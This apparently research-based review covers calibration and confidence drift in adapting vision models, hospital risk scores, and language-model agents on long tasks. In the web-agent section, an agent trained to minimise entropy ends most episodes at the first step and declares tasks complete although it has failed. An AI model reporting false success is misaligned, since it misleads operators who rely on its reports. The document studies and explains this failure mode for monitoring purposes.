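Lim and colleagues propose resetting a model only when it starts predicting the same few categories for every image. For each batch, their method averages the logits over all the images and converts the result into probabilities. If these are more concentrated on a few categories than their recent average, the method resets part of the network. The size of the difference determines how many layers it resets, starting from the output end, where earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins. A penalty then pulls the most important weights back towards averages saved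 from before the reset.

The new resets were added to ROID, a strong 2024 method that already blends the original weights back in. On the hard streams, accuracy was 12.5% with ROID alone, 15.4% with regular full resets and 22.2% with the new resets. On the medium streams, the corresponding scores were 40.5%, 40.1% and 42.8%, so the choice of reset mattered much less where collapse was not a danger. A classifier that is right 22% of the time is too inaccurate to deploy, so the hard streams are best seen as a stress test.

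The knowledge lost in a full reset matters most when conditions recur, as they would for a delivery robot that encounters fog every winter. In another test, the same four corruptions repeated 20 times. With regular full resets, ROID's accuracy was 35.6% in the first round and 35.8% in the last, because it kept relearning what the resets had erased. With selective resets, its accuracy rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

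To save this knowledge, the method has to reset the model before the damage spreads. When Lim and colleagues delayed the resets of an ETA-based model, its average accuracy on the repeating corruptions dropped from 36.9% to 28.3%. The saved averages then included damaged weights, so the model kept learning from its own errors after each reset. NASA's DART spacecraft had the same problem when each reset restored a faulty velocity.

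A batch can also be concentrated without anything being wrong, for example when a camera keeps recording the same kind of object. Comparing the batch with a recent average allows for a lasting imbalance, but a sudden one can still cause a false alarm. False alarms seem to do little harm, however. When a selective reset hurt, the average loss was 2.5 points, and the model recovered in 32 batches. In one test, a lower trigger level caused more false alarms but improved accuracy.

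Researchers disagree on whether partial resets work better than full ones. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, triggers a reset when entropy moves unusually far from its recent average in either direction. On nine medium-difficulty streams of a million images each, this scored 44.2% with full resets and 41.7% with partial ones, compared with 41.6% for RDumb's fixed schedule. In the tests by Lim and colleagues, replacing partial resets with full ones lowered accuracy on the hard streams from 21.4% to 16.0%. Mishra's partial reset moves every weight part of the way back, which leaves some damage in every layer, whereas Lim and colleagues fully restore the layers most likely to be damaged. Mishra's study is also small and has a single author, so the evidence currently favors restoring selected layers.

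### A web agent that ended its tasks at the first step

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *One Rollout Is All You Get*, tried entropy minimisation on a language-model agent that operates websites from screenshots. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B and got one attempt, or episode, at each task. Training then lowered the average entropy of the agent's predictions for each next piece of text it had written in recent episodes. It changed only a small add-on to the model and used no information about whether the agent had succeeded.

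The first set of tasks came from VisualWebArena, which has copies of a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum. The agent went through 137 tasks three times, and the researchers restored the sites after each round. They ran the whole experiment three times and compared the agent with a frozen one, whose weights never changed.

| VisualWebArena | Successes in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Episodes ending at the first step | Entropy in the first and last quarter |
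|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent, average of three runs | 22, 18, 21 | 36, 35, 33 | not reported |
| Entropy minimisation, run 1 | 18, 4, 1 | 55, 90, 117 | 0.116, 0.014 |
| Entropy minimisation, run 2 | 22, 10, 4 | 48, 53, 83 | 0.113, 0.012 |
| Entropy minimisation, run 3 | 20, 6, 8 | 48, 87, 76 | 0.114, 0.014 |

The frozen agent succeeded in 61 of 411 episodes. With entropy minimisation, the agent succeeded in 23, 36 and 34 episodes across three runs, while its entropy fell eight- to ninefold. By the third round of the first run, it ended 117 of the 137 episodes at the first step by giving an answer or declaring the task complete. The agent had stalled, but it reported success instead of asking for help.

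On 108 tasks from WebArena, a similar benchmark, entropy fell about as much but the agent did not collapse. Its three runs succeeded in 66, 58 and 70 of 324 episodes, compared with an average of 65 for the frozen agent. The results probably differ because the frozen agent already ended a quarter of its VisualWebArena episodes at the first step, but only about one in twenty on WebArena. Training strengthens whatever the agent already tends to do, and an episode that ends immediately trains it only to stop. In one WebArena run, such episodes rose from 6 in the first round to 18 in the third, so a longer test might have ended in collapse there too.

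Wang and colleagues got better results by having another language model judge each episode from its screenshots and actions. The agent trained on the episodes judged successful and on the useful opening parts of some failed ones. Its success rate rose from 14.8% to 20.9% on VisualWebArena and from 20.1% to 24.9% on WebArena. On VisualWebArena, about half of the episodes that the judge accepted had actually failed, but using a perfect judge did not improve the results. When the agent's own model did all the judging, the agent lost most of its improvement on VisualWebArena but not on WebArena.

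Training with a judge may still cause drift over a longer period. On VisualWebArena, the agent's average episode grew from 6.0 steps in the first round to 8.9 in the third, and the share of episodes that reached the 30-step limit rose from 4% to 15%. In a variant that copied the accepted actions exactly, 74% of WebArena episodes reached the limit by the third round. Deleting the add-on restores the original agent exactly, but Wang and colleagues did not test how to decide when to delete it.

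Language models can also train on a majority vote. The model answers a question many times, and training rewards the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model answers it 25 times independently. The majority is right about 85% of the time if each answer has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 15% of the time if that chance is 40%. Voting therefore improves the training signal on questions the model usually gets right and worsens it on those it usually gets wrong. As with entropy, the model becomes more consistent in both cases.

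### Why falling entropy passes for competence

In a choice between two options, an entropy of 0.116 corresponds to a confidence of about 97.5%, and an entropy of 0.014 to about 99.8%. A gate that required the equivalent of 99% confidence would have blocked a typical VisualWebArena episode at the start of the first run and allowed it at the end. In the third round, the three runs together succeeded in 13 of 411 episodes (3%), compared with 15% for the frozen agent. The same gate would also have opened on WebArena, where the agent still failed four out of five tasks.

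An operator would see confidence rise and requests for help fall, as would also happen if the model were adapting successfully. An ordinary model's confidence is useful evidence of accuracy because training rewarded the model for being right. Once training rewards confidence directly, confidence can rise without any change in accuracy. This is a form of threshold drift, even though the threshold's value stays fixed, and raising the threshold would help only briefly. In the example with the 60% and 40% groups, a threshold of 0.98 would still separate right answers from wrong ones when the added number is 5, but further training would soon push both groups past it.

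Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, treat extremely low entropy as a sign that the model has collapsed. Their method restores the original weights when average entropy falls below a small limit. An ordinary confidence gate would let the agent act at those same values. An agent that adapts in this way therefore needs an upper limit on its confidence as well as a lower limit for acting.

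Operators are safer watching a measure that training does not directly reward. The concentration measure of Lim and colleagues had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a hard stream. For a web agent, the share of episodes that end at the first step would have given a warning by the second round. Press and colleagues found that the size of the weights grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed, so it is less useful as a warning.

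Another option is to stop rewarding low entropy. The method of Bar and colleagues pushes the entropies of new predictions towards the pattern they had on the original data. If nothing has changed, the model should stay roughly as it was, and in their two-category example it did. After a shift in the inputs, the method restored most of the lost accuracy. It could still cause overconfidence if the new images are harder. A model that was 90% accurate in clear weather might be only 70% accurate in fog, but this method would push its confidence back towards the clear-weather level.

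Audits take little work here because collapse lowers accuracy so much that a small sample can reveal it. If accuracy falls from 45% to 5%, a model that used to get about 9 of 20 randomly chosen images right will now get about 1. A person could label 20 images in a few minutes. The audits have to be frequent, since the pseudo-labelling model lost almost all its accuracy within a single change of corruption.

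## Hospital risk models followed over years of use

The vision models and web agents failed because they kept changing themselves. Most hospital risk models have the opposite problem, because their formulas stay the same for years while patients and treatments change. These models use a patient's age, symptoms and test results to estimate the chance of an outcome such as death or kidney injury. They are not agents, since a doctor or nurse decides what to do, but hospitals often use a fixed threshold on the estimate as a gate. Hospitals also record what happens to each patient, and these records go back much further than any for language-model agents.

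Emergency departments in Greater Manchester use a formula called T-MACS to estimate the probability that a patient with chest pain has a heart attack or a closely related condition. If the estimate is below 2%, the patient can usually go home. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (Reynard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 40% of patients fall below this threshold. The formula combines signs such as sweating and vomiting with the blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A patient with none of the other signs falls below the threshold with a troponin reading of up to about 9.8. If the odds of a heart attack doubled for patients with the same signs and readings, that limit would have to drop to about 2.0 to keep the risk below 2%. The formula would still clear a patient with a reading of 9.8, whose true risk would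 be almost 4%.

### EuroSCORE's predictions and the actual deaths

EuroSCORE estimates the chance that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Its developers published it in 1999, using data from operations in 1995, and surgeons worldwide adopted it. The largest follow-up covers 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarises the follow-up's results, which appear in the first two rows of this table.

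| Operations | Version | Average predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Ireland, start of 2001–2011 | Original | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Britain and Ireland, end of 2001–2011 | Original | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| 43 countries, 2010 | Original | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| 43 countries, 2010, patients kept aside for testing | EuroSCORE II | 3.95% | 4.18% |
| Netherlands, 2013–2019, range over three-month periods | EuroSCORE II | 3.4–4.2% | 1.9–3.6% |

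In Britain and Ireland, the model went from predicting about 1.4 deaths for every actual death to 2.7. Deaths fell, but predictions rose because surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients, possibly encouraged by better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare. The formula included the extra risk factors but not the better care. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports that the death rate among patients in their eighties halved over 15 years, to 4.4%, although their average EuroSCORE stayed high. It suggests that these patients may also have become fitter for their age, which the formula does not reflect because it uses age in years.

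Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012), in *EuroSCORE II*, replaced the formula using 22,381 operations from 2010. The new version was accurate on held-out patients, but they came from the same hospitals and the same three months. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, applied it to 103,404 later Dutch operations and found that it consistently predicted too many deaths. Its performance did not change substantially over the seven years, so this looks more like a poor fit to Dutch hospitals from the start than like drift.

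EuroSCORE went 13 years between versions. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, contrast it with QRISK, a British model of heart attack and stroke risk whose developers update it every year. Even a newly updated model can lag behind, because if a risk changes steadily over the five years of data used to fit the model, the model will match the middle of that period, not the end. EuroSCORE's developers say on their website that the second version also needs recalibration, and they are working on a third. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality* (2026) adjusted the formula using 45,016 Dutch bypass operations, which improved its calibration on Swedish patients.

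Nashef and colleagues note that hospitals also use EuroSCORE as a benchmark for the quality of their surgery. An outdated benchmark can hide bad results. By 2011, if a British hospital had average patients and twice the average death rate, 5.6% of its patients would have died. The original model predicted 7.6%, so the hospital would still have appeared better than expected.

### A good ranking with the wrong percentages

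Researchers call this loss of accuracy in the percentages "calibration drift". The ranking of patients held up much better. In the British and Irish study, Hickey and colleagues found that the original EuroSCORE's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout.

When a change affects most patients in a similar way, a risk model can still rank them as well as before even though its percentages are wrong. Suppose better care reduces everyone's odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) by the same factor. The order of patients by risk stays the same, but all the percentages are now too high. If patients with a score of 20% now die 10% of the time, their odds have fallen from 0.25 to 0.11, a factor of 2.25. An alert set at 15% still goes off for them, and for everyone else whose true risk is above about 7%. To make the alert go off only above a true risk of 15% again,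 the hospital would have to recalibrate the scores or raise the threshold to about 28%.

An outdated alert can do more harm than good. A threshold of 15% makes sense if catching one real case is worth as much as avoiding about 5.7 false alarms (0.85/0.15). Out of 100 alerts for patients with a true risk of 20%, 20 are real and the 80 false ones cancel out 14 of them, which leaves a net benefit of 6 cases. At a true risk of 10%, only 10 alerts are real, and the 90 false ones outweigh them by the equivalent of 6 cases. An evaluator who looked only at the AUROC would miss this change from net benefit to net harm.

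The effect of overestimating risk depends on whether a high score triggers an action or blocks it. In an example from Van Calster and colleagues, doctors recommend a biopsy when the risk of serious prostate cancer reaches 10%, so overestimates lead to unnecessary biopsies. If EuroSCORE overestimated risk, a surgeon who refused to operate above a certain score would turn away patients who would have done well and, like a lender with one-sided feedback, would not learn of the mistake.

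### Which kinds of model drift fastest

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven kinds of model to predict which patients would develop a kidney injury during a hospital stay. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on each later year up to 2012. Over that time, the share of patients with such an injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that kept predicting the 2003 rate would have overestimated the risk by about a quarter.

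Every model overestimated the risk but kept its ability to rank patients by risk. The overestimate grew over time for the regression models, which add up weighted risk factors. It stayed small and stable for the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overestimates mainly to the falling injury rate. The differences between model types coincided with changes in how strongly each risk factor predicted injury.

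Simpler models sometimes hold up too. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* made the same comparison for deaths within 30 days of admission and found that a regression model with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models”*, discuss a comparison of models on British heart surgery from 2012 to 2019. Random forests and a related method did best, but all the models got worse. The main measure combines calibration, ranking and usefulness in one number, so it does not show which of these declined.

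Davis and colleagues built their models from old records, so no doctor had acted on the scores. The drift must have come from changes in patients, care and record-keeping. When a model is in daily use, doctors who act on its scores can also change the outcomes it predicts.

### When treatment makes a correct warning look wrong

Suppose a model warns that a patient with an infection is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and blood pressure stays normal. In the records, this successful warning looks like a false alarm. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models that prompt the most effective treatment may therefore appear the least accurate.

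Retraining on these records can be dangerous. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 30% chance of dying without treatment and a 10% chance with it, and that staff treat anyone with a score above 15%. The original model gives these patients 30%, so staff treat them and 100 die. A new model that learns from those outcomes gives the next 1,000 such patients 10%. The alert no longer goes off, so nobody treats them and 300 die. The next retraining puts the score back at 30%, and the cycle starts again.

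A gentler response to the score avoids these swings but can still end badly. Suppose staff treat patients more intensively the higher their score, so that the death rate is

30% × (1 − 2 × score).

With the original score of 30%, 12% of patients die. Retraining lowers the score to 12%, which leads to less treatment and a death rate of 22.8%. With further retraining, the score and the death rate converge at 18.75%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but more patients die than with the original score, which looked far too high.

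Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that repeated retraining can make risk scores either drift or stall, depending on how strongly the outcome responds to the score. Their analysis assumes that each new model is fitted only to the latest group of patients and ignores the treatment that the old score prompted. A hospital that records this treatment, or keeps data from before the model's introduction, can update the model more accurately. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model does not guarantee better predictions once the model is in use.

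Using a model can also make its predictions come true. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that decides who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted survival chance of at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and they die. Retraining then lowers the estimate to 0%. It stalls there, because even if ECMO improves enough to save these patients, the hospital will not find out. The usual accuracy checks would miss the problem because the predictions keep coming true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can rank patients as well as before while its use harms them, and that a worse ranking after deployment may be a sign that the model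 is helping.

One remedy that Liley and colleagues discuss is a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom the hospital does not use the score. This is a form of audit. If the hospital in the first example chose 50 of the 1,000 patients at random and none of them got treatment, about 15 would die instead of 5. From their death rate, the hospital would estimate the untreated risk at about 30%, give or take 13 percentage points, which is enough to show that 10% is wrong. Ten extra deaths would be a serious harm, though far fewer than the 200 caused by the mistaken retraining. In practice, doctors would treat many of these patients on their own judgement, so fewer would die, and the hospital would be measuring the risk under ordinary care without the score.

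Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest models that estimate a patient's risk under each possible treatment. These models avoid the loop in principle, but they need data from randomised trials or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. A simpler step is to record how often staff follow the alerts. If staff nearly always follow them and the predicted harm rarely happens, the model may be working well.

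A language-model agent could learn the same false lesson from its logs. Suppose it refers risky commands to a person, who corrects them before they run. If the log records only that the tasks ended well, a confidence score retrained on it will rise for those risky commands, and the agent will stop referring them. To prevent this, the log has to include the person's corrections.

### COVID-19 models that checked themselves

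Calibration usually drifts over years, but during the pandemic it drifted within months. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) used data from 7,346 patients in the first weeks of the pandemic in New York to train three kinds of model to estimate whether a COVID-19 patient would survive for 28 days after admission. They then tested the models on 25,677 patients admitted up to April 2022. Survival rose from 77% in the early period to 89% in the later one.

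The main model's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.772 on early patients at a hospital left out of training to 0.758 on later patients. But its average calibration error grew from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points. Over a wide range of thresholds, acting on its estimates would have been worse than ignoring them.

The team then simulated a model that monitors itself. After every 500 patients, the program checked the calibration error on the latest 2,000. If the error was above 3 percentage points, it corrected the model using those 2,000 patients. This reduced the overall error to 1.6 points and worked about equally well for all three kinds of model. The correction changed only two numbers, one that shifts all the scores up or down and one that spreads them out or pulls them together. Shifting the scores alone brought the error down to 2.1 points. Rebuilding the model with new weights for its risk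 factors brought it to 1.4, hardly better than the simple correction.

A larger window reduces the effect of chance on the observed death rate but takes longer to fill. With 2,000 patients and a death rate of 11%, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 0.7 points, so an average gap of 3 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 patients, chance would typically move it by about 2.2 points and cause many needless updates. At the study's average admission rate, 2,000 patients took about eight weeks to arrive, and the program had to wait another 28 days to learn whether the last of them had survived. It kept using the old correction in the meantime. Levy and colleagues found that a simulation without this wait gave overly optimistic results.

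They ran the test on stored records from one health system, so it does not show whether the updates would have improved care. They also chose the window and the 3-point limit by rerunning the simulation on data up to November 2021, which covers most of the test period. The same settings might perform worse on new data.

The updates also did not account for treatment that the scores had prompted. Triage teams at these hospitals made extensive use of an earlier version of the main model to help decide the level of care and when to send patients home. If some patients survived because a low predicted chance of survival got them more care, the updates would have raised the predictions for similar patients later. Calibration error would have fallen whether the disease had become milder or the warnings had helped patients survive, so it cannot show which of these an update reflected.

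Reynard and colleagues planned a similar test of T-MACS on about 14,000 past hospital visits. Patient representatives wanted people to oversee the updates at first, so the simulation would start with a year of quarterly updates, then switch to updating after every patient. Jenkins and colleagues warn that with frequent updates, a patient whose condition has not changed may get a different risk estimate from one day to the next. With a fixed threshold, that difference could change the decision.

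## Language-model agents that report confidence during long tasks

A hospital model usually estimates a patient's risk from one set of facts, and its estimates drift over years. A language-model agent can report its confidence at every step of a task, so an operator could in principle stop a failing run before it wastes money or does damage. That works only if confidence midway through a task is related to the outcome, and in long web searches the two were hardly related.

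### How to get a confidence score from an agent

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language-model agent is to ask for one. The agent writes a number from 0 to 100 next to each action, or reads through the record of its work and states the chance that it succeeded.

Confidence scores can also come from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens, or pieces of text, that it writes. Suppose an agent's command consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. Their product is 0.68, but long commands get low products simply because they are long, so many methods use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.88 here. The designer then has to turn the step scores into one score for the run, for example by taking the first, last, lowest or average score.

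Another way to get a confidence score is to run the task several more times and count how often the outcome matches the original. If two out of three extra runs match, the score is 0.67. With three extra runs, the task takes four times as much computation, and the score isn't available until they have all finished. An agent that sends emails or spends money can't safely repeat a task outside a simulator.

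Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared these approaches on five models and four sets of tool-use tasks in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*. Agreement among runs was often the best predictor of success. Asking the model to assess its own run was the best low-compute method in most settings, but no approach was reliable everywhere. How well token probabilities predicted success depended heavily on how the steps were combined. For one small model on telecom tasks, the product score had an AUROC of 0.23 when taken from the first step and 0.73 when averaged over all steps. These figures are rough because the telecom set had only 114 tasks, but a rule for combining steps that works for one agent could rank failures above successes for another.

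### From single steps to whole tasks

If an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). But real steps are not independent. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on 60% of its tasks and has a 2.5% chance of a mistake at each step of the other 40%. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes about 63% of tasks without a mistake.

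An agent can also complete a task despite making some mistakes. If its mistakes are independent and it can repair four out of five, it completes 82% of tasks. All three agents could report 99% confidence at every step and be perfectly calibrated about their steps, so an operator can't work out the chance of completing the task from those reports.

Lin and colleagues measured the first effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to find and move objects. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the average success rates over 50 steps gave an expected rate of 14% for runs with no wrong step, but the actual rate was 27%.

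Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from intermediate points of failed runs and measured how often the agents succeeded from there. AI judges had labelled the first mistake in each run, but at 66% of the labelled steps the chance of success did not drop. An agent can therefore be right to doubt a step even when that step does not lower its chance of success.

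### Confidence during long web searches

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Last Step Matters* whether an agent's confidence during a task predicts the outcome. They used five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The agents could search the web and read pages, making up to 80 tool calls per run. The 646 questions came from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh, ask for facts that are hard to find online, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) asks expert-level questions. Each model attempted every question eight times, for a total of 25,840 runs.

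At the end of a run, the agent's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of four measures based on token probabilities had a mean above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all five were still below 0.70. The halfway and 90% figures exclude runs shorter than 11 steps. Classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62.

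Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters whose students won the prize, and finally combined the two. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% during these searches, then rose to 85% when it found the right man. The low scores applied to searches it had abandoned before answering.

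To count switches, the researchers looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of HLE runs, with averages of 8.5, 4.7 and 1.3 switches per run. In a hand-checked sample, this method found only about three quarters of the switches, so the true numbers are probably higher.

Confidence became more informative after the last switch. On BrowseComp questions of medium difficulty, the AUROC of one model's confidence rose from 0.54 just before the switch to 0.82 five steps after it. It also rose on easy and hard questions, so difficulty alone does not explain the change. However, the later measurement was also closer to the answer, and confidence might have become more informative anyway. An operator also cannot tell during a run which switch will be the last.

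The agents' final confidence ranked the runs well, but the percentages were inaccurate. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, although only 31% of these runs succeeded. At the end it was still 65%. Rejecting every answer with a final confidence below 90% would catch about 76% of the failures, and 88% of the rejected answers would be wrong. Since about 62% of all runs failed, these averages imply that roughly a third of the accepted answers would also be wrong. An operator who expected the 90% threshold to give a 10% error rate would be badly mistaken from the first day, before any drift. Applied at the halfway point, the same threshold would reject about 93% of all runs, effectively stalling the system.

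### Intervening midway or trying again

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for an agent to use its own doubts to correct itself during a run. The agent writes down its confidence and the reason for any doubt, and keeps both in its working memory. If confidence falls below a threshold, usually 0.8 or higher, the agent pauses and proposes several new actions that address the doubt. It chooses among them by how often each one comes up and how confident it is in each. If it is still unsure, it rereads the full history of the task and tries again.

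In ALFWorld, this reduced the calibration error of the agent's final confidence from 0.31 to 0.17. Keeping the doubts in memory without pauses reduced it to 0.11, so simply seeing its earlier doubts seems to make an agent less overconfident. In a simulated online shop, the full method reduced the error from 0.34 to 0.19.

Li and colleagues compared this method with BrowseConf, which checks confidence after the agent has finished. If confidence is below 90%, the agent is told that its previous answer was probably wrong and starts again, making up to ten attempts. For a similar number of steps, retrying gave more accurate answers than pausing midway, with both models and on all three benchmarks. This fits the other results, in which low confidence halfway through a web search was weak evidence of trouble and the agents often changed direction without being told to.

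An agent can retry a failed web search because the search changes nothing. Starting again can't undo deleting a customer's files or paying the wrong supplier, and confidence reported at the end of such a task comes too late to prevent the mistake. Even a weak early signal may therefore be worth using, if only to decide which runs a person should check before the next irreversible step.

### Why some studies find useful signals earlier

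The task accounts for part of the difference. Li and colleagues also gave three of their models tasks from TerminalBench, in which an agent works on a computer by typing commands. The table compares the AUROC of stated confidence on these tasks with its average on the three web research benchmarks.

| Model | Web research, halfway | TerminalBench, halfway | Web research, end | TerminalBench, end |
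|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

All three models gave more useful early signals on TerminalBench. Commands there create and change files, so early actions limit what the agent can do later, and only half of the runs contained a switch. But switching can't be the whole explanation. HLE runs switched less often than TerminalBench runs, and confidence midway through them was still a poor guide. (The comparison is not exact, because the halfway figures leave out the shortest runs, which probably switch least.)

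The studies also measure different kinds of confidence. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, the agent rated how likely its next action was to find useful information, not how likely its final answer was to be right. The researchers therefore used two other prompts to have one model judge whether its current path would lead to the right answer. Early confidence was still weak and again improved sharply near the end, so the wording does not explain the main result.

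What the confidence score measures matters more in robots. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It used the average probability of the chosen movement as the robot's confidence that the whole task would succeed. In simulated tasks, calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. At first, the robot has seen little of the scene. Near the end, it may already have made success impossible and still assign a high probability to its next movement. The web agents' confidence was most useful at the end because by then they were judging a finished answer.

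Zollo and Zemel suggest stopping a robot only when its confidence is low for that stage of the task and it is close to an object. In one simulated run, the robot's confidence dropped before it reached a wine bottle and knocked it over, so this rule might have prevented the accident. In another, confidence fell below the limit while the robot was grasping an object, but the task still succeeded. Applying the rule also requires knowing how far along the task is. Zollo and Zemel, like Li and colleagues, calculated this afterwards from the length of each run, but an operator at step 20 cannot tell whether the run will last 25 steps or 80.

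Other studies combine steps from different stages of a run, which can make a score look better than it is if the score simply changes over time. In ALFWorld, failing runs tend to continue to the 50-step limit, so the step number alone predicts failure. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the step number had an AUROC of 0.76 for one small model, compared with 0.53 for the agent's own forecast of success. For another small model, the forecast's AUROC was 0.29, meaning that higher confidence tended to accompany failure. On short questions, the step number did not help predict failure for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model's forecasts ranked runs better but were overconfident at every step.

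An early signal may also reflect only how hard the task is. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model to forecast at each step whether the whole task would succeed. The reward for a forecast c is 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the task fails, a forecast of 0.9 receives 0.19 and one of 0.3 receives 0.91. The expected reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability of success. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, training raised the AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79–0.86.

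Hathidara then trained agents during live runs and looked at the first three steps, when elapsed time says little about the outcome. The AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10. The agent had mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. This could help an operator decide which tasks to give to a person from the start, but is less useful for catching a run that has begun to go wrong.

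Better calibration can also be mistaken for better prediction. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) summarises the token probabilities of a whole run in 48 numbers, such as how much confidence varied and how it changed from step to step, and fits a simple model to predict success from them. On HLE, the model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.66 for the agent's stated confidence, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. It rose by about 0.1 on two easier sets of questions. These results are for completed runs, so they do not conflict with the weak signals found halfway through web searches.

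Differences in both tasks and measures therefore explain the disagreement. The comparison with TerminalBench is the best evidence that tasks matter, because it used the same models and found a large gap for two of the three. Most of the other encouraging results concern finished runs, corrected percentages, or scores that partly reflect time or difficulty. The early part of a run still contains some real information about the outcome, particularly in tasks where one action limits the next. *Divergent Paths* (2026), for example, trains a separate program to predict the outcome of unfinished runs. The paper reports that, with a threshold of 0.9, the program stopped 45% of runs early on one set of tool-use tasks and 37% on another. Its predictions for these runs were right 84% and 90% of the time, and stopping them reduced the total number of steps by 20% and 16%.

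### When a better score changes what a robot does

A better uncertainty score is useful only if it changes whether the agent acts. Gaus and colleagues compared seven scores for robots that recognise what a person is doing, then act or defer. Some scores came from a single prediction, others from 30 slightly altered copies of the same model or from three separately trained models. All seven scores had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.67 on their main benchmark.

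Moving the threshold had a far larger effect than switching to another score. When each score deferred the same share of cases, the others agreed with the simplest one on at least 97.8% of decisions, so replacing it would change at most 22 decisions in 1,000. Because the share of deferrals stays the same, half of these changes would be from acting to deferring and half the reverse. Even if every change were an improvement, the robot would take at most 11 fewer wrong actions.

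The robot also has to be accurate enough at its task before any of these scores help. Gaus and colleagues trained the same classifier on between 5% and 70% of the data to find the accuracy at which its uncertainty began to rank errors reliably. That accuracy was about 33% on a benchmark with 20 activities, 58% on one with seven and 70% on one with eight. No single minimum applies to every task, so an operator has to find it for each one. Near the minimum, gating may not reduce errors. On the 20-activity benchmark with half of the video frames removed, the error rate was 56% with and without the gate.

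In the navigation simulation, the robot collided substantially more often if it drove straight on when it deferred, instead of waiting safely, whichever score it used. The simulation was very simple and arbitrarily converted the seven activities into three directions of travel, so the comparison between scores is more reliable than the collision rates.

All seven scores came from models with the same design and training data, so they probably failed in the same cases. On the main benchmark, the classifier was on average more confident about activities that were not in its training data (74%) than about those that were (66%). Applying another formula to the same predictions is unlikely to fix that, but new information might.

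Li and colleagues had a second language model watch BrowseComp runs for signs of trouble, such as repeated searches that found nothing. Halfway through a run, its warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.93 to 0.81. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) finds that a model's internal activity can also predict failure before its behaviour is as good a predictor. An operator could use a monitor early in a run and the agent's own confidence at the end.

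### Thresholds after a change of model version

These studies test confidence within one task at a time, and their longest runs last only tens of steps. They do not show whether a threshold that works at first will still work after months of deployment. In that time, stored experiences may make the agent more or less cautious, or the operator may replace the model.

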